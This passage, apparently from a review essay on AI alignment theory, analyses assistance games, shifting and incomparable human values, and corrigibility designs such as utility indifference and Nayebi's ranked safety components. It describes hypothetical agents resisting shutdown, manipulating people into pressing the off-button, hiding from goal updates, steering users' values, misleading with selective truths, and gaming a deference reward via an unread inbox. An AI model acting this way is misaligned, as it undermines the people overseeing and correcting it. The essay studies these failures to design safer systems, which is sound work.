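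An example from Carroll and colleagues makes it unlikely that a ninth objective would get every case right. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Her case has the same states, rewards and transitions as Bob's, so any objective that depends only on the mathematics must treat the two alike. Yet many people would nudge Diana and would not show Bob conspiracies. A designer could add detail to the model to tell the cases apart, but would then have to decide which details make influence acceptable.

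Uncertainty about θ does not resolve these examples either, because in all of them the system already knows every reward function and exactly how each one changes. It has nothing left to learn about what Bob or Diana wants at any time, but it lacks a rule for weighing what they want at different times. It could ask them for one, but Bob would give different answers before and after seeing the conspiracies.

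In a model of a whole population, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that people do worse the more strongly AI systems hold them to their past preferences. Updating the systems' model of the user quickly can offset part of the harm. But quick updating is in tension with the results on Bob, because a system that closely follows people's latest values has more to gain from changing them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that judging a system only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences cannot show whether it respects people's choices or has shaped what they want.

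### Values a person is still discovering

Even a person with stable values may not know them yet. Chan and colleagues represent this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. A player faces several slot machines, or "arms", that pay out at different unknown rates, and must balance trying new arms against using the best one found so far.

In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, and a robot decides whether to pull that arm or another. Unlike the human in a standard assistance game, she doesn't start out knowing how good each option is, and learns this from the payouts she sees. The robot never sees a payout, so it has to work out which arm she likes from her suggestions.

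In this model, it is easy to help someone who already knows what she wants. If she suggests the best arm more often than any other, the robot can pull the arm she has suggested most, and the total reward it is expected to lose stays finite however long the game lasts. If she is still learning what she wants, helping her is at least as hard as learning from the payouts directly, where the expected loss keeps growing, though slowly.

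The robot's simple rule can also fail badly with a learner. Suppose she always suggests the arm with the best average so far. If a good arm gives no reward on its first few pulls, she stops suggesting it. A robot that copies her favourite never tries that arm again, so they can stay with a worse one forever. Chan and colleagues show that another robot does better with such a learner. It pulls every arm from time to time, whatever she suggests, but less and less often, and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion. Her averages then become accurate, and she comes to favour the best arm.

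This robot helps by overriding her to give her experience she would not have sought. It then relies on her judgement of that experience.

People who learn badly on their own can be easy to help. One simple strategy is to suggest the same arm again after a payout and a different one after a failure. A person using this strategy alone keeps wasting a fixed share of her turns on bad arms. But a robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last pull paid out, so when payouts are 0 or 1, the right robot can do as well as the best possible player who sees every result. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this pair scored 3.5 points less than always pulling the best arm would have, while the best unassisted player scored 3.2 points less.

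The robot's model of the human mattered a lot in these simulations. A learner who nearly always chose the best arm so far gained 2.1 points from a robot trained to help that kind of learner. With a robot that assumed she already knew what she wanted, she scored 4.0 points less than she did playing alone. After watching five choices, an observer with the same false assumption could estimate some learners' values less accurately than it had at the start. The simulated humans all followed simple strategies, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people may learn differently.

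In one version, the robot chooses at each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human choose. The trained robots began by trying the arms themselves to show the human what each was like. Then they let her choose and watched. In the last rounds they pulled the arm they took to be her favourite without consulting her. So these robots deferred only in the middle of the game, when she had learned something that they had not yet learned from her. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) studies an algorithm that selects the information people see, and also finds that the best way to help depends on how well a person can learn and how much later results count.

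### Questions on which nobody has a view

The bandit suggests how an agent might treat a question that is new to everyone. Suppose Rob finds a kind of hotel nobody has stayed in. As in the first hotel case, he thinks a night there could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, so booking one is worth 10 on average. Alice has no idea whether she would like it, so her answer would be a coin toss. Asking her first is worth only 5, because she would turn down half the good nights along with half the bad ones. In general, an agent that expects any net benefit from acting gains nothing by deferring to someone who is only guessing.

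If Alice will need ten nights and one night is enough for her to learn what she thinks, Rob's best plan is to book the first night without asking and then let her decide. The first night is worth 10 on average and each of the other nine is worth 18, for a total of 172, compared with 100 for booking all ten nights without asking. As long as Rob recognises that Alice can learn, he still defers to her, but only after the first night.

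This plan works because a bad night does little harm and leaves Alice's values as they were. For many new questions of value, neither is true. A town that allows a new technology on trial may not be able to withdraw it afterward. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, substantially change what a person values, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* adds that these experiences are mostly inaccessible to an AI assistant. If Alice becomes a parent and is glad, she may have discovered something about her old values or acquired new ones. An agent that arranges such an experience "so that she can find out" might be doing what the trainer does for Diana, or what the other system does to Bob.

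The bandit model also assumes that there is something to discover, because its payout rates exist before anyone pulls an arm. On a question nobody has considered, people may have no hidden answer for experience to reveal, and may have to decide what to value. An agent could still model this as uncertainty about a θ that people do not know, but it would then treat their decision as a possibly mistaken measurement of θ.

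### Values with no common scale

Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a rich country with no political freedom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses this choice as an example of a "preferential gap", in which the options are incomparable. If the person found the two options equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would lead her to move. If she found them incomparable, she could accept that the higher salary makes moving somewhat better than before and still be unable to choose.

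A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An agent that assumes such a function would see her hesitate, conclude that the options are nearly equal, and treat the salary as decisive. Benavoli and colleagues found that it may also attribute her hesitation to irrationality and defer to her less. Tan and colleagues warn that an AI system might steer people into particular careers or forms of society because it ranks those options highest, even though the people themselves have not formed a preference.

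They trace the problem to the idea that preferences are basic. In their account, a person facing a choice first evaluates the options by several standards, such as freedom or security, then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and finally decides. The weighing depends on the context and can leave some options unranked. A record of her choices shows only her final decisions. Someone who learned from it that she once chose security over freedom would not know her reasons, and so could easily misjudge what she would choose in a new situation.

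A common defence of utility functions is that a person without one could be exploited, for example by a series of trades that each look acceptable but leave her worse off. Tan and colleagues cite recent work showing that she can avoid this if she never accepts something worse than an option she has already turned down. They therefore deny that rationality requires her to rank everything. But they allow that uncertainty about the utility function may remove some dangerous incentives, and they do not claim that assistance games must fail.

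In *The Specification Trap*, Austin Spizzirri objects that an agent in an assistance game cannot doubt that a person has a utility function, because every candidate in its prior is one. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If so, there is no true θ for the agent to find, however broad its prior or however much evidence it gathers. He also argues that modelling values as a utility function is itself a value judgement, which the designer makes before the agent observes anyone.

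A designer could respond by scoring each option separately on each value and letting the agent rule out an option only if it is worse than another option on every value. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement, but the agent must still choose among the remaining options, and he sees only three ways for it to do so. It can apply hidden weights, pick arbitrarily, or leave each decision to a human, which he says does not scale.

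His objection to the last of these is weaker than the other two. People could not rule on every small trade-off, but an agent could bring them the few hard choices that matter and handle the rest. Berlin's view is also contested. If liberty and equality can be compared, but only roughly, a utility function might be a tolerable approximation for most decisions. Even so, Spizzirri identifies a doubt that asking more questions cannot resolve. If Alice says there is no answer to whether freedom matters more to her than security, an agent whose candidate reward functions all contain an answer can only treat her reply as weak evidence about what the answer is.

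### Values as the outcome of deliberation

A defender of assistance games can reply that θ need not stand for present preferences. It could stand for a person's considered judgement, meaning what she would think after learning the facts and reflecting on them, or for the result of a rule of deliberation, such as a vote after a public debate. Alice's changes of mind would then be steps towards θ, and deliberation would be unfinished on any question where nobody yet has a view.

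Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has decided how to score whole histories, including every change in the person's values, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single fixed reward function. Each state must then record everything that has happened so far. But the proof assumes that someone has already decided how to score histories, and making that decision was the difficulty with Bob and Diana.

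They also doubt that anyone could learn a person's considered judgement in practice. One way would be to correct her present answers for every bias and gap in knowledge, which would require an accurate model of all her errors. The other would be to put her in an ideal state of mind and ask her. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who analysed moral judgements in terms of such an ideal observer, thought the observer would have to be omniscient.

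It also matters whether θ refers to what Alice would conclude if she deliberated or to what she actually concludes. If it is what she would conclude, the agent can try to predict her conclusion, and she never needs to deliberate. The argument about fully updated agents then applies. Once the agent trusts its prediction more than her present opinion, it has no reason to wait for her. If θ is what she actually concludes, her deliberation matters in its own right, but the agent gains by steering her towards a conclusion that is easy to satisfy. A designer could forbid steering, but would then need to specify how Alice would have deliberated without the agent, and might end up with a system that does nothing.

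A rule of deliberation leaves more open than a list of values, but it still fixes who takes part, what information they receive, when the process ends, and how the agent learns the result. Spizzirri makes this objection to philosophers who hold that people construct moral truths through rational procedures. These philosophers disagree about which procedure is right, and data about human behaviour cannot settle the disagreement.

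The meaning of the words in a rule can also change. A designer might require consent before any major decision, using "consent" to mean explicit approval. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still follows the rule, but people now need to ask whether approval was free of manipulation, which nobody had considered when the designer wrote the rule. Spizzirri calls regular updates the right direction, but between updates the system still works towards a fixed target. He would prefer a system whose whole way of understanding values can change as it interacts with people, and admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable.

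Deliberation can also end without an answer. If Alice reflects for years and still cannot rank freedom against security, a rule that has to produce a reward must invent a ranking for her. A designer could instead let the rule return "undecided" and have the agent leave such matters to her, which would respect her values better than an invented ranking. But the agent would then defer because its designer told it to, not because it expected to learn anything about its reward.

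## Deference that does not rest on uncertainty about reward

A designer who tells an agent to leave some matters to Alice gives it a reason to defer that no evidence about her values can remove. Researchers were trying to build such agents before the off-switch result appeared. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe an agent that lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not deceive them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and builds only agents that do the same. They had considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function but thought this would not be enough. For example, an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might not know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would want to find out but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

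### Indifference to the off-switch

Soares and colleagues study an agent with a shutdown button. Its designers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

- shuts down if someone presses the button;
- has no incentive to prevent this;
- has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it;
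- builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise maximises U_N.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2, the agent gains by blocking the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by alarming them.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making the agent indifferent between the two. His scenario was an AI of uncertain motives and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that takes action a and then has its button pressed receives U_S plus a correction:

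f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, and the paper proves that it would not give up any utility, however little, to change the chance of a press. The proof still holds if the agent learns more about human values.

But the agent is also indifferent to whether shutdown works. Suppose it writes software for machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop on command would take slightly longer. The correction compensates the agent in full for anything that goes wrong after a shutdown, so it won't spend the extra time.

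The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when its luck is bad. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected utility given no press is 10. The correction also gives the agent 10 after a press, so building the arm raises its overall expected utility from 5 to 10.

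Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open, and in September 2026 *The Veto Variable* still cited them for the view that nobody knows how to build an agent that stays indifferent to correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes a different approach. Suppose that making coffee is worth 10 under an agent's present goal, that there is an even chance of people replacing the goal before the coffee is made, and that hiding from them reduces the payoff by 1. An ordinary agent expects 5 from staying in view and 9 from hiding, so it hides. The transformation scores each action as if the agent could reject any new goal without penalty, so staying in view scores 10 and hiding still scores 9. The agent therefore stays in view, and its transformed goal has it accept the update if one comes. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports that the method produced corrigible behaviour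 in simple grid environments, and in language models that received the transformed goal in a prompt. Until someone updates the goal, though, the agent pursues the original one, including any mistakes in it.

### Five ranked components

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides an agent's utility into five components and gives the safety components more weight than the task. The paper uses the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, but also lets the agent send messages to the human. The weights below are invented for illustration, on the assumption that the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and that any lasting side effect gets the full penalty.

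| Component | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 7 |
| Switch access | 0 if the agent does not affect whether the switch works, down to −1 if it does | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if a range of other goals stays as achievable as if the agent had done nothing, down to −1 if not | 3 |
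| Task | The ordinary reward for the job | 1 |

The agent maximises the weighted sum, so it waits when it can. Acting at once would lose it 14 on deference and gain it at most 13 elsewhere (8 on truthfulness, 3 on low impact and 2 on the task).

In the second hotel case, Alice's answers were wrong 2% of the time, so asking her was worth 39.68 and booking was worth 40, and Rob booked. Scaled to fit between −1 and 1, that difference is less than 0.01, which is tiny compared with a penalty of 14. With Nayebi's components, Rob would ask instead, even if he knew exactly what Alice wanted and expected her to answer incorrectly. His deference would survive full updating because it doesn't depend on uncertainty about the reward.

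### What the theorems guarantee

Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round. If the weights are far enough apart and the task reward is bounded, every optimal policy waits for the human whenever it can, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids lasting side effects. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. The theorem does not assume that the agent is uncertain about the reward or that the human is rational.

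A second theorem allows for error. Its bound on the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or causes a lasting side effect depends on the margins by which the safety components outweigh competing ones. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 3 and 1. If the agent's estimate of its total utility is never off by more than 0.01, and imperfect planning lowers its utility by at most 0.01, the bound is (1 + 1/3 + 1) × (0.01 + 4 × 0.01), or about 12%. Nayebi's abstract refers to components learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every possible history. That is much harder to achieve with a neural network, which can be accurate on average but badly wrong about one plan.

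The third theorem extends the result to many rounds and to sub-agents that inherit the five components. It requires each margin to be larger than

2B_max × γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and B_max is the largest total reward the agent could get in one round. B_max is 20 with the weights above, and the smallest margin is 1, so γ has to be below about 0.024. Other weights do not help much. The conditions that Nayebi places on them imply that B_max is always more than 4.5 times the smallest margin, which means that γ must be below 0.1 and a reward two rounds away must count for less than a hundredth of one now. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between weights as γ approaches 1, but this raises B_max too.

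The bound on failure over T rounds also multiplies the agent's errors by a factor that exceeds 10^(T−1) when γ is this low, which is more than a billion for ten rounds. A better proof might need weaker conditions, but the current theorem covers only very short-sighted agents, and only for a few rounds unless they are almost free of error.

Nayebi also proves that whether an agent is corrigible, meaning that people can intervene, is logically independent of whether it benefits them. If Rob always asks before booking and Alice keeps approving terrible hotels, he is corrigible but harms her. If he books without asking and happens to choose well every time, she benefits even though she cannot stop him.

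In the single-round game, Nayebi recovers a guarantee that the human does not lose on average by adding two assumptions from Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. The human must be vigilant, meaning she stops every proposal she should expect to be worse than shutdown, and shutting down at the start must not be harmful. Vigilance is close to the rationality that the original off-switch theorem assumed. Nayebi's agent defers to the human even when she is not vigilant, but the guarantee then no longer applies.

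Over many rounds, the guarantee of benefit nearly disappears. The stated bound is informative only if the agent expects at least the maximum possible task reward in every safe history, and even then it allows no error.

Finally, Nayebi considers an attacker who rewrites the agent. No computer program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi calls the framework "implementable" in the 2025 version of the paper. In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi instead calls it a complete formal solution, but not a turn-key one for current language models.

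Soares and colleagues had argued that a penalty for deception only encourages an agent to look for ways of influencing people that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. Heavier weights do not remove that incentive. Suppose Rob wants Alice to approve a hotel that has a sea view but is next to a building site. He can mention the view and leave out the building site. Everything he has told her is true, so he gets the full score for truthfulness. Nayebi replies that the low-impact component blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. A hotel booking can be cancelled, so that component would not stop Rob.

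### Deference as something the agent wants

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contrasts deference that an agent wants, either for its own sake or for its user's, with deference that arises only because the agent is unsure of its reward. His essay *Corrigibility* uses the word very broadly. He would like AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed and remain in effective control. He argues that a well-meaning agent that does what its user would want at each moment will be robustly corrigible, since users generally want this kind of help.

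This kind of deference can exist inside an assistance game. Suppose Alice likes to choose her own hotels, and making the choice herself is worth 1 to her. If her answers are wrong 2% of the time, asking is now worth 40.68 and booking is worth 40, so Rob asks. Further evidence would only make him surer that she wants to be asked. Full updating therefore strengthens this reason to defer while removing the one that came from uncertainty.

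But Rob first has to learn that Alice cares about making her own choices, and he never will if none of his candidate reward functions allows for it. Her mistakes can also outweigh this preference. If she is wrong 5% of the time, asking is worth 39.45 and he books without her. Christiano accepts that uncertainty alone stops producing deference in the limit, but thinks an agent might plausibly learn what being corrigible involves well enough for this not to matter. People give plenty of evidence that they want to stay in charge of machines, but less evidence of how much they would sacrifice to do so. A capable agent would need to know how much they would sacrifice when it thought they were wrong.

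Max Harms, another alignment researcher, would avoid the trade-off by giving the agent no goal other than corrigibility. In an interview published by Robert Wiblin, he argues that any further goal, such as curing cancer, creates drives that work against corrigibility. Harms calls his own plan "extremely dangerous" and would prefer to slow down AI development if possible.

An agent can also learn when to consult people without a model of their preferences. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) take a trained agent whose behaviour is fixed and add a layer that decides at each step whether to act or ask, while the human simultaneously decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. In their simplest test, both sides learn from penalties for unsafe steps and for interaction, and the agent learns to ask near lava and act alone elsewhere. The human can override the agent only when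 it asks, so the designer's penalties have to cover everything people would have wanted to stop.

### What has to be right, and what it costs

Assistance games need a prior that includes the person's real values and an accurate model of how she behaves. Nayebi's design can defer without either, but the designer must define waiting, shutdown, truth and impact. This is a shorter list, but its terms are still hard to define. Soares and colleagues ask what shutdown should mean for an agent partway through constructing a building. If the agent stops controlling its machines at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for days.

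The two approaches also fail in different ways. When Rob's model did not include dogs, he made 25 bookings that each left Alice 3 worse off before he thought it worth asking her. With a built-in rule to ask, he would have proposed the same 25 hotels, and she could have refused them all. At a fee of 0.01 per question, she would have lost 0.25 instead of 75.

Suppose the designer defines waiting wrongly, so Rob counts an unanswered message as approval. He could send each request to an inbox that Alice never reads and still receive the full reward for deference. An uncertain agent in an assistance game would have some reason to make sure she had replied, because her reply would give it information about the reward. An agent rewarded for waiting has no such reason unless its task reward gives it one.

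Always asking also makes the agent less useful, especially when people make mistakes. In the second hotel case, deferring to Alice loses 3.6 if she is wrong 10% of the time, and 20, half the value of the booking, if she answers at random. Utility indifference avoids this loss because, until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N that assigns zero probability to anyone pressing it. For the same reason, it does not prepare for being stopped.

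These designs also differ in what they keep open. An indifferent agent may be certain of its objective, and people decide only whether it continues. Nayebi's agent may also be certain, but what it does still depends on the human's reply, however much it learns. Its conduct therefore stays open for longer than that of an agent in an assistance game. But the agent still chooses what to propose, so Alice cannot approve a hotel that Rob never mentions.

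Nayebi's agent is only partly open to having its values revised. People can switch it off and build another with different values. The 2026 version also penalises the agent for changing its own values, or getting people to change them, compared with what would have happened had it done nothing. The agent therefore gains nothing by blocking a revision that people were going to make anyway. But if they asked it to help rewrite its values, the penalty would give it a reason to refuse, whereas Soares and colleagues preferred an agent that would help.

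### Mistaken and harmful orders

Defenders of assistance games object that an agent that always obeys will also obey bad orders. Milli and colleagues showed that a robot with a correct model of a fallible person does better by sometimes overruling her. Most people would want a self-driving car to overrule a toddler, for example.

The reply to this is that people can usually recover from wrongly switching off a good agent, since they lose its work only until they switch it on again, although that loss is serious on a motorway. They may not get another chance if a bad agent wrongly overrules them. This is why, with a catastrophe at stake, people had to be about 97% sure of an agent's prior before preferring one that resists shutdown.

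Nayebi's agent also does not carry out arbitrary commands. In the one-round game, the human can only allow or stop what the agent proposes, and the low-impact component gives the agent a reason not to propose irreversible harm. This component helps only with harms that the designer's measure of impact detects.

Malicious orders are a problem for both approaches. An agent whose only goal is corrigibility would be "amoral", in the words of Wilbin's summary, and would serve whoever was in charge. An agent in an assistance game maximises the reward of the human it is paired with, so if that person wants to hurt someone, better knowledge of her values makes the agent more dangerous. Assistance has an advantage only when a person's orders conflict with her own values.

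*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests a middle course of requiring obedience to shutdown requests only in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing such requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. The car could then ignore the toddler and obey a parent. But someone still has to determine whether the circumstances apply. If the agent does this, a mistaken belief can lead it to ignore a legitimate order, much as it could in an assistance game. If the designer writes a fixed list, the agent will follow it even in situations the designer did not foresee.

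### Combining the two

Nayebi's proof allows the task component to be an assistance game. Rob would then use his uncertainty about Alice's values to decide which hotel to propose and what else to ask her, while the deference component made him wait for her approval. A mistake in his prior would lead to poor proposals, which she could refuse. The task reward would have to be bounded, though, so that Rob could never judge a disaster bad enough to justify acting before she answered.

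Some work from 2026 brings the two approaches closer together. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes a robot steerable within an assistance game whatever its starting belief, but only towards goals already on its list. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) describes a personal assistant that combines uncertain estimates with explicit authority. The assistant can never observe its user's condition directly, so it has to estimate that condition, state how sure it is and remain open to correction. What it may do depends on a mandate, which is a standing authorisation. The user can revoke the mandate at any time, and this ends the assistant's authority however sure it has become about what the user wants.

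Ferreira separates the power to revoke an assistant's mandate from the power to turn the assistant off, which belongs to its owner. A company might run an assistant under a customer's mandate. The customer could then withdraw permission, and the company could shut the system down. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether a trained assistant would respect a revoked mandate when its own estimate favoured carrying on.
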